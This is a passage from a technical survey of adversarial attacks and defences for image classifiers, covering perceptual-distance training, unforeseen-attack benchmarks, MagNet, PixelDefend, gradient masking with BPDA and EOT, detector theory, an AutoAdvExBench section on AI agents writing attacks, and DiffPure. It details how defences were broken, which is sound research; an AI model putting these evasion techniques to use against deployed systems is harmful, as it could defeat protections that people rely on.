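LPIPS can fail in two ways. It may assign a small distance to a change that people notice, so PAT gives up accuracy to withstand changes that don't belong in the set. It may also assign a large distance to a change that nobody notices, which leaves an invisible attack outside the set. The second failure is more dangerous, and there is good reason to expect it, because the distance is computed with AlexNet, an undefended classifier whose activations can shift a lot in response to faint changes. An attacker who knew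 which network defined the distance could search for such changes.

Networks trained with PAT also still make many errors inside the set of perturbations PAT trains against. The AlexNet version was trained with an LPIPS budget of 1, but LPA reduced its accuracy to 9.8% with a budget of 0.5. On ImageNet-100, no network exceeded 2.4% accuracy under LPA. PAT therefore doesn't achieve the low worst-case loss that would guarantee protection against every attack in the set. Its robustness to StAdv and the other attacks is an experimental result that might not hold against a better method of searching for adversarial examples.

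Dai and colleagues note in their work on unforeseen attacks that the LPIPS set already contains a large portion of the changes used in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. PAT did well on attacks it had not trained on, but its perturbation set was designed to include many of these kinds of changes.

### Limiting how far the scores can move

Dai and colleagues also looked for conditions under which robustness on a training set S extends to a larger set T. They measure how far a network's features h can move across a set N, a quantity they call variation:

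V(h, N) = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

The maximum is over all pairs x₁ and x₂ in N(x), and the average is over images. If σ limits how quickly the final scores change with the features, and ρ limits how quickly the loss changes with the scores, then

loss over T − loss over S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

This holds because T contains S, so the worst image in T and the worst image in S both lie in T, and the variation limits how far apart their features can be. If ρ and σ are both 1 and the variation over T is 0.3, the worst-case loss over T is at most 0.3 higher than over S.

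A defender can measure variation only over S, so Dai and colleagues need an "expansion function", a rule that limits the variation over T given the variation over S. For a linear feature extractor, doubling the budget doubles the variation. But if S contains only the clean image, the variation over S is always zero, so it can't be used to limit the variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for a class of linear extractors and sets based on l1, l2 and similar distances. For neural networks, they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of training set, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over the larger sets they tried. They warn that the bounds can be loose.

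Their training method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to adversarial training:

λ · max ‖h(x') − h(x'')‖, for x' and x'' in S(x)

In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the penalty limits how much the class scores can differ between any two altered versions of an image. The penalty would be zero for a constant classifier, so the usual adversarial loss is still needed.

For a CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity changes of 8/255, the penalty raised union accuracy over a wider set of attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%. Accuracy against the changes used in training rose slightly, from 47.47% to 48.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. The penalty reduces clean accuracy much less when added to PAT with AlexNet, as these CIFAR-10 results show (in per cent). The union covers the same four attacks as before.

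| LPIPS budget in training | Penalty | Clean | l-infinity | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | No | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | Yes | 72.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

With the smaller budget, the penalty recovers most of the larger budget's union accuracy and keeps clean accuracy at 85.1%. At the larger budget, it triples accuracy under LPA, which addresses PAT's weakness inside its own set.

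### ImageNet-UA

Defences are hard to compare when their designers choose their own test attacks. In 2019, Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a shared set of test attacks that designers were not supposed to train on. The first version had six attacks: l1, a warping attack called Elastic, and four new ones, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

The new attacks alter the image through a visual effect instead of adjusting each pixel value separately. Snow scatters flakes over the image and then uses gradients to adjust their brightness and direction. Fog uses gradients to adjust the settings of an algorithm that draws fog, and Gabor adjusts the settings of a striped noise pattern in the same way. JPEG alters the image in its compressed form. The changes can be plainly visible and far exceed the usual l-infinity budget, but they must follow the pattern of the effect. The gradient search matters a great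 deal, because faint snowflakes adjusted this way exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

Strength settings for snow and fog have no common unit. Kang and colleagues therefore measure an attack's difficulty by the best accuracy that adversarial training on that same attack can reach. They choose six strengths for each attack so that these accuracies are similar from one attack to the next. A defence's score on an attack, called UAR, is

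100 × (sum of the defence's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies)

If the specially trained networks' accuracies add up to 330 and the defence's add up to 198, the defence's UAR is 60. The summary score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks.

On ImageNet-100, ordinary training scored an mUAR of 14.0. Training on l-infinity changes did best with a budget of 4/255, scoring 42.3. Raising that budget to 16/255 increased the UAR for l-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but reduced mUAR to 37.5, so a test with l-infinity attacks alone would have ranked the worse network higher. Training on l2 changes reached an mUAR of 50.7. Training on both kinds took twice the computation and added only 0.2 points.

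*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024) later expanded the benchmark with 18 new attacks. Eight of the benchmark's 19 attacks count towards the new score, UA2, including Glitch, which splits the image into bars and shifts their colours, and Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured shapes. UA2 is the average accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength, without dividing by a specialist's accuracy. In a multiple-choice test, people correctly labelled 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the clean ones, so most of the attacked images still showed their original class. Glitch was the hardest attack for people, who correctly labelled 80.2% of its images.

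The table gives some of the ImageNet results, in per cent.

| Network | Clean | PGD, l-infinity 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, l2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, l-infinity training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

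The leading network, DINOv2, learned from a very large set of unlabelled images, without adversarial training. Its lead is doubtful because the UA2 attacks search with PGD and so may overstate its robustness. PGD reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 and to only 14.4% at 8/255, although four times the budget should do much more damage. Two of AutoAttack's components reduced its accuracy to zero at 2/255.

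Other methods also improved on plain adversarial training, and there is less doubt about the attack in their case. On ImageNet-100, PAT scored 26.2%, or 29.5% with variation regularisation, compared with 25.0% for the best l2-trained network. The regularisation lowered clean accuracy on this dataset from 75.0% to 69.4%. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined l-infinity training with PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images. This raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Adversarial training on 50 million synthetic images gave a UA2 of about 51%, with clean accuracy above 92%.

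### What a published list can show

Kang and colleagues advise researchers not to train on the test attacks, and the expanded benchmark makes this a rule, but nothing enforces it. Kang, Sun and colleagues' public code repository, *advex uar*, provides the attacks, their calibrated strengths and networks trained on them. Others can use it to check published results, but the attacks stay unforeseen only for designers who avoid using them. Even a designer who never trains on them can test many versions of a defence and report the one with the highest score. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside for tuning the eleven attacks that don't count towards the score. This helps, but some of them resemble the scored attacks. Whirlpool, for instance, warps the image, as Elastic does.

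A low score is strong evidence against a claim of general robustness, because one successful attack is enough to refute it, but a high score supports a much narrower claim. The test's attacks are ones that researchers had already thought of and could optimise with gradients, not a random sample of what attackers will do next. The average also hides weak points that an attacker could choose to exploit. The ViT-base network averages 25.8%, but it scores 52.6% on JPEG and 8.1% on Kaleidoscope.

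Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, report average and worst-case results separately. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against 180 attacks, made up of nine kinds at 20 strengths each. Their score for each attack is the defence's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained on that attack. The highest average score was 67.76, for a network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity changes with extra data. The highest worst-case score was 3.30, for PAT with variation regularisation. That defence's accuracy under at least one attack was therefore no higher than 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Very strong attacks alone can't explain the low score, because it is measured relative to a network trained on the same attack.

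Warping attacks were the hardest, and the best average score on Elastic was 38.48. Longer PAT training improved the average but lowered the worst-case score, because robustness to Elastic declined. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones in these PAT experiments, whereas scale improved robustness on a single l-infinity set.

### Patches not seen in training

*Position* (2024) notes that most work on unforeseen attacks concerns changes people can't notice, and that there is little theory to predict which other attacks a defence will withstand. Adversarial patches are a practical example of a visible attack. An attacker can print a patch as a sticker and place it in a scene, where it covers only a small area but can change that area completely.

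In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten ready-made patches to ImageNet photographs, with and without random noise. The table gives average accuracy (%) for four ordinary classifiers with no defence against patches.

| Classifier | Clean | Patch | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.08 | 29.78 | 1.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70 | 60.85 | 12.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10 | 82.68 | 62.84 |
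| Swin-Tiny | 85.74 | 83.71 | 66.09 |

The last two, both transformers, lost only about two points to the patches. But this was a transfer attack, using patches optimised against ResNet-18 and two other older networks, and patches made for the transformers could do much more damage. The comparison also lacks results for noise alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the further loss comes from combining noise with patches.

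Kumar and Agarwal also trained detectors on clean images and a single patch, then tested them on the other nine patches. Detectors using features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, were the most accurate on the training patch, at close to 100%. On unfamiliar patches, features from a vision transformer worked better. Accuracy on the training patch was therefore a poor guide to which features would generalise, even though none of the new patches had been designed to evade the detector.

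## Input filters and detectors, from MagNet onwards

Kumar and Agarwal trained patch detectors on one patch, and the detectors performed unevenly on others. A defender can avoid choosing an attack to train on by training only on clean images and treating any image that doesn't resemble them as suspect. A detector built this way rejects suspect images, and a filter purifies them. These defences are attack-agnostic in that no adversarial example influences their training, but most have failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

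### How MagNet works

Meng and Chen (2017) base *MagNet* on the idea that natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Adversarial examples mostly lie off the manifold, where the classifier had no training images. MagNet is meant to reject images far from the manifold and move nearby ones back towards it.

It does both with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that turns an image into an internal representation and then rebuilds the image from it. Meng and Chen trained theirs on clean images alone, so a clean image should come out almost unchanged, while an unusual one should change more. An incoming image x, with rebuilt version ae(x), goes through these steps:

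1. A detector measures the reconstruction error, ‖x − ae(x)‖, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold.
2. Another detector runs the classifier on both x and ae(x), and rejects the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.
3. If no detector rejects the image, the reformer passes ae(x) to the classifier in place of x.

The thresholds are also set using clean images, and the classifier needs no retraining. On MNIST, Meng and Chen chose thresholds so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images. Reconstruction error was enough for detection on MNIST, so they compared class probabilities only on CIFAR-10.

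The table gives some of their results, in per cent. An altered image counts as a success if MagNet either rejects it or classifies it correctly. The l0 distance is the number of pixels changed.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 86.8 |
| FGSM | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
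| C&W, l2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| C&W, l-infinity | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| C&W, l0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

Because rejecting an adversarial image counts as success, MagNet can score higher under attack than on clean images. Some of the tests were also easy. For example, the FGSM budget on MNIST was 0.01, a thirtieth of the usual 0.3, and the undefended network classified 91.1% of the attacked images correctly.

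The C&W attack has a "confidence" setting. Raising it pushes the altered image further past the decision boundary but requires a larger change to the image. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's reformer worked best on low-confidence images and its detectors worked best on high-confidence ones. MagNet scored lowest at intermediate confidence, but still above 80%.

### Secret autoencoders

Meng and Chen generated all these images by attacking the classifier alone. When they ran the C&W attack on the classifier and reformer together, accuracy fell to about zero. They thought this was unavoidable, because any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples and an attacker who knows every parameter can search for them.

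The MagNet paper therefore proposed defending against a "graybox" attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its parameters. The idea came from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as the key stays secret. MagNet would hold many autoencoders and pick one at random, with the choice acting as the key. The CIFAR-10 version used eight, trained with an extra loss term that pushed their outputs apart. An attack on one autoencoder almost always succeeded when MagNet used that one, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it used another. When MagNet picked at random, accuracy was about 81%.

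That figure is roughly seven-eighths of 92.5%, so it mostly reflects the one-in-eight chance that MagNet picks the autoencoder the attacker targeted. The attack did not target all eight autoencoders at once. Meng and Chen also removed the detectors for this test, because the published version of C&W could not handle several networks making separate decisions.

Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke MagNet without learning its secret parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for an image x' that minimised

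‖x' − x‖² + c · (classifier loss, summed over the reformers) + d · (detector loss, summed over the detectors)

The classifier loss falls as the network's prediction moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong class, and the detector loss is zero once a detector accepts the image. A search over c and d balances the three goals. Carlini and Wagner made their detectors stricter than MagNet's, so that images that passed them would probably pass MagNet's too.

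The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. It needed somewhat larger changes than an attack on an undefended classifier, with the average l2 distance rising from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The comparison with cryptography fails because autoencoders trained on the same data share weaknesses, whereas learning how to defeat 32 cryptographic keys should not help an attacker defeat another.

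In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used no information about MagNet in their attack. They attacked the undefended classifier with a method based on l1 distance, and the resulting images easily bypassed MagNet on both datasets. This result bears most directly on the attack-agnostic claim, because Meng and Chen had tested MagNet only on l0, l2 and l-infinity changes. They had conjectured that it would generalise to other attacks because it was not trained on any.

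Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar filter that did train on FGSM images. On average, its "cleaned" images were further from the originals than the adversarial examples were. Such a filter is itself a neural network, so an attacker can make it amplify a perturbation instead of removing it.

### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, replaced the autoencoder with a model that estimates how probable an image is. Their model, PixelCNN, goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

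p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on clean images and found that it gave adversarial examples much lower probabilities, even when the changes were barely visible. A detector can therefore compare a new image's probability with those of the training images. If only 499 of 50,000 training images have a probability equal to or lower than the new image's, its p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01, which is evidence that it came from a different distribution.

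PixelDefend purifies an image by searching for a more probable one nearby. It goes through the pixel values one at a time, uses PixelCNN to compute the probabilities of all 256 brightness levels, and picks the most probable level within a fixed distance of the original. On CIFAR-10 that distance was 16, so a value of 100 could become anything from 84 to 116. Choosing one value at a time doesn't guarantee the most probable image overall, but finding that image would take too much computation.

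The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same ResNet architecture. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack Song and colleagues tried, with an l-infinity budget of 8 levels.

| Defence | Clean | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with BIM | 87 | 32 |
| PixelDefend | 85 | 46 |
| PixelDefend and training with FGSM | 88 | 69 |
| Adaptive PixelDefend and training with FGSM | 90 | 70 |

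Changing every value by up to 16 levels can damage clean images, so the adaptive version purifies only images whose probability looks suspicious. Song and colleagues chose the probability threshold using knowledge of the likely attacks and acknowledge that this version is "no longer attack-agnostic".

The PixelDefend abstract describes the defence as attack-agnostic and reports an improvement in accuracy from 32% to 70%, but the 70% comes from the adaptive version, using a classifier also trained on FGSM images. PixelDefend alone reached 46%. Most of the further gain came from the FGSM training rather than the adaptive version's tuned threshold, since the fixed version scored 69% with the same classifier.

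All these attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by computing gradients through every step of the purification. The gradients nearly vanished, and after about ten hours of computation on 100 images, the attack returned them unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the full system were hard to find, but released their code and invited others to try.

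### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which hid many errors in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks, also explains why the attack on the whole PixelDefend system failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three common causes in defences:

- An operation such as rounding has no useful derivative.
- Random choices change the gradient each time the defence runs.
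- A very long computation makes the gradient vanish or explode, as in PixelDefend.

A filter that rounds every value to the nearest tenth turns both 0.52 and 0.53 into 0.5. Such a small change to the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the value past 0.55 turns it into 0.6, which may be enough to change the prediction.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Zhou and colleagues used to test ARN, gets round this by leaving the filter out of the gradient calculation. If g is the filter and f is the classifier,

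gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the filtered image g(x)

In the rounding example, BPDA takes the classifier's gradient at 0.5. If that gradient favours a higher value, the attack keeps raising the input until it crosses 0.55. The approximation is reasonable when g(x) is close to x, which is usually true of a filter because it must leave clean images recognisable. For other operations, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attack must still use the real filter to compute the prediction at every step. When Athalye and colleagues left PixelDefend's filter out of both the prediction and the gradient calculation, the attack failed completely.

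Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Instead of using the gradient from one run of the defence, the attacker averages several:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) · (gradient from run 1 + … + gradient from run n)

If four runs give gradients of +3, −1, +2 and 0 for one pixel value, the average is +1, and the attack raises the value. An attack that used only the second run would have lowered it. Averaging finds a change that works across most of the defence's random choices, so the attacker doesn't need to predict them. An attacker can also combine BPDA and EOT against a filter that is both random and impossible to differentiate.

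A reader can therefore check whether an evaluation computed gradients through the entire defence, and whether it averaged them over any randomness. Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. MID's results showed two of them, because FGSM beat PGD and transferred images beat most of the white-box attacks. The other three are:

- An attack with no limit on the change doesn't always succeed.
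- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attacker's success.

These signs can reveal masking, but some cases show none of them, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They warn that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test.

### The surveys of 2018 and 2020

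Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, under the designers' attacks and the new ones.

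| Defence | Method | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50 | 0 |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image, for instance from patches of clean images | Over 60 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable values | 46 | 9 |

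"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was run.

Masking can also make adversarial training less effective, because a network trained against an attack weakened by masking learns to resist only the weak attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training appeared to have 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, without the encoding, kept 47%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

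Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They went on to break thirteen defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, without needing new techniques. The defences' designers had usually known about BPDA and EOT but applied them in ways that didn't suit the defence.

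ME-Net deletes pixels at random, fills in the gaps, and classifies the result. Its original evaluation used BPDA and repeated the whole attack several times, but didn't average the gradient within each step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of 35% with that kind of attack, then reduced it to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone.

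Another defence, Mixup Inference, blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. Its designers tested it by averaging several finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that had largely failed. Averaging the gradients at every step of the attack instead reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the undefended network's 42.5%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences. It says that adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which gives guarantees by adding noise, have held up, though each has serious limitations.

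### An unknown attack and a known defence

MagNet and PixelDefend resisted many attacks that their designers had not used in training, as long as those attacks ignored the filter. But the filter and the classifier together form a single larger classifier. An attacker who knows about the filter can search that larger classifier for errors just as in the original one, even if the defender trained the filter without using any attack.

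A perfect filter would not solve the problem either. Defense-GAN, one of the defences in the 2018 survey, replaces each image with a similar one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs that looked almost the same as real digits but that the classifier got wrong. An ideal filter would pass such images on unchanged. The real Defense-GAN is imperfect and altered many of them, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against it and succeeded only 45% of the time. Its remaining accuracy of 55% is therefore partly due to the filter's errors.

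Researchers also use diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, as filters. These models may represent clean images far better than PixelCNN does, but testing them still requires attacking the filter and classifier together.

### Detectors that train without attacks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), also by Carlini and Wagner, tested ten early detectors and found ways past all of them, even though a detector seems to have an easier task than a filter because it only has to flag a problem. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The detectors relied on properties that their designers had wrongly thought intrinsic to adversarial examples.

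A detector can rely on features that particular attacks produce but that other adversarial examples lack. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed adding random noise to an image and rejecting it if the class scores shifted unusually. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this caught standard attacks because PGD tends to produce images on which the classifier is abnormally confident, while C&W stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the prediction.

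Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by choosing a clean image from another class and altering the image under attack until its scores matched the clean image's. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4% for attacks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. It caught 17% of the score-matching images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and the classifier got every image wrong.

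Later detectors take more care to model only clean data. Cheng and colleagues' anomaly detector uses two measurements. The first detects deviations from clean-image statistics in the least significant components, the directions in which clean data vary least. The second uses the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how a function curves. An attacker who knows both measurements can try to keep them in the normal range.

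Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that MagNet's autoencoders have the wrong goal, because an autoencoder that rebuilds an image faithfully may rebuild the perturbation too. Theirs instead learns to preserve the classifier's predictions, by minimising

KL( M(x) ‖ M(AE(x)) )

where M gives the class probabilities, AE is the autoencoder, and KL is the divergence that MID also uses. The rebuilt image doesn't have to resemble the original, and after an attack it can look like noise. If M(x) and M(AE(x)) differ too much, the system flags the image and uses the prediction on the rebuilt version.

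The C&W attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.15% to zero. When the attacker ignored the defence, the new autoencoder restored accuracy to 80.5%, while one with the same architecture trained to reproduce pixels restored it to only 16.5%. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy on the rebuilt images fell to almost zero.

Vacanti and Van Looveren found that detection held up better. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For C&W attacks on CIFAR-10, the area was 0.93 when the attacker ignored the defence and 0.77 when the attacker knew it.

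The second figure is probably too favourable. The attack targeted the classifier's prediction on the rebuilt image, and the classifier still classified 90.57% of the altered images correctly when given them directly. The two predictions therefore often disagreed, and the detector measures that disagreement. An attacker who wanted to evade it would look for images on which both predictions were the same wrong class.

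Vacanti and Van Looveren also found that replacing the autoencoder with a less-trained copy restored accuracy under the C&W attack from almost zero to 67.59%, and they suggested combining several such copies. MagNet also relied on a change of autoencoder to weaken attacks, choosing one at random, but this failed when the attacker targeted many autoencoders at once.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

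Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a strong detector would also make a strong classifier possible. He counts a detector as robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the right class. From any such detector he builds a classifier that never rejects anything. Given a possibly altered image z, the classifier works as follows:

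1. Run the detector on z. If it doesn't reject z, return its class.
2. If it does, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the class of that image.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach z, the search in the second step must find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. The detector correctly classifies every image it accepts within ε of x, so the classifier returns the right class.

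The proof works for any distance measure and resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, but this detector rejects some clean images, and its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

The classifier's second step is usually intractable for a deep network because it requires searching every nearby image. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. He found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, which none of their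 designers had mentioned.

MagNet's results fail the same test. On CIFAR-10, it had 86.8% clean accuracy and detected or correctly classified every FGSM image at a budget of 0.05. If FGSM were a worst-case attack, these results would imply a classifier with 86.8% robust accuracy at 0.025, or about 6/255. That is higher than the 79% Tramèr cites, and at a larger budget.

Tramèr discusses one weak point in the argument, which is that an impractically slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. A strong detector would then be less surprising. He replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness by allowing more computation during classification, and that the main limit seems to be training data. His construction needs no more data than the detector does. Because this reply depends on current knowledge, the argument gives grounds to suspect a strong detector but doesn't prove any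 particular one wrong.

Under the theorem, detectors also have an advantage over classifiers, because they can be equally robust at twice the perturbation distance. If the 73.71% robust accuracy of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 classifier is close to the true value at 8/255, an equally robust detector exists at 16/255, though it might be too slow to use.

For defences with proofs, detection results are already close to those implied by classifiers. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 detector with the slow detector that his theorem derives from the best certified classifier, and finds that their guaranteed error rates differ by less than three percentage points.

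### AI agents that write attacks

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, which leaves many defences without an independent test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can do this work. The agent receives a description of a defence, usually the original paper, along with its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark scores the result by running the defence on those images, so nobody has to judge whether the attack was well designed.

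To collect defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published methods in simple code as exercises.

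An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Since the exercises also come from published defences, much of the gap probably reflects the difficulty of untidy research code. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't settle whether a defence works, because they may have run the defence with poor settings or in a simplified form.

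Some of the defences already had published attacks, which could have been in the models' training data. This seems to have made little difference, since giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate.

The results are relevant to Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion concerned fixed procedures such as AutoAttack, whereas an agent can read about a defence, form a hypothesis about its weakness and revise the attack when it fails. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models from 2024 and early 2025, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI agents have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so the 21% probably understates what current agents could do.

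## DiffPure: removing perturbations with a diffusion model

PixelDefend cleaned images by moving them towards values that were more probable under a model of clean images. Diffusion models produce far more convincing pictures, and several groups have used them to purify images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, DiffPure, and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Later attacks lowered this to 42.75%, mainly by using better gradients.

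### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, researchers add Gaussian noise to clean images and teach a network to remove it. The trained model can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure starts this process partway through, from a noisy copy of the incoming image:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, up to a chosen time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).
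2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. At each step, the network estimates which direction leads to more probable images, the image moves slightly that way, and the process adds a little fresh noise.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step follows the equation

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

where x_adv is the altered image, z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the step multiplies every value by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by about 0.06, roughly a fifth of the noise.

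Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and altered images never increases as the noise grows. For example, two pixel values that differ by 0.06 are easy to distinguish, but after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 is added to each, their distributions overlap by about 93%.

The theorem doesn't give the distance between the distributions at t* = 0.1, though, and small differences add up over 3,072 values. If the attacker changes every value by the full budget, the l2 distance between the clean and altered images is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Someone who had both images could then tell which one a noisy copy came from more than 99.99% of the time. The noise hides the perturbation in any one pixel but not in the whole image, so DiffPure's robustness also depends on how the reverse process and the classifier handle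 the remaining traces.

If t* is too small, the added noise leaves most of the perturbation in place, but if it is too large, the noise erases the features that identify the class, and the reverse process may then produce a convincing image of a different class. In Nie and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The DiffPure paper also proves an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but the limit is very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, one term of the limit is about 27, whereas the largest perturbation at 8/255 has a length of about 3.5. The proof therefore doesn't show that purification brings an altered image closer to the original.

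### What DiffPure claims not to know

The diffusion model trains only on clean images, without any attack or classifier. Nie and colleagues say that purification methods of this kind make no assumptions about the form of the attack, and they call DiffPure "agnostic to the threat model". The claim means that DiffPure needs no knowledge of the search procedure, the perturbation set or adversarial examples. DiffPure doesn't rely on secrecy either, since Nie and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked.

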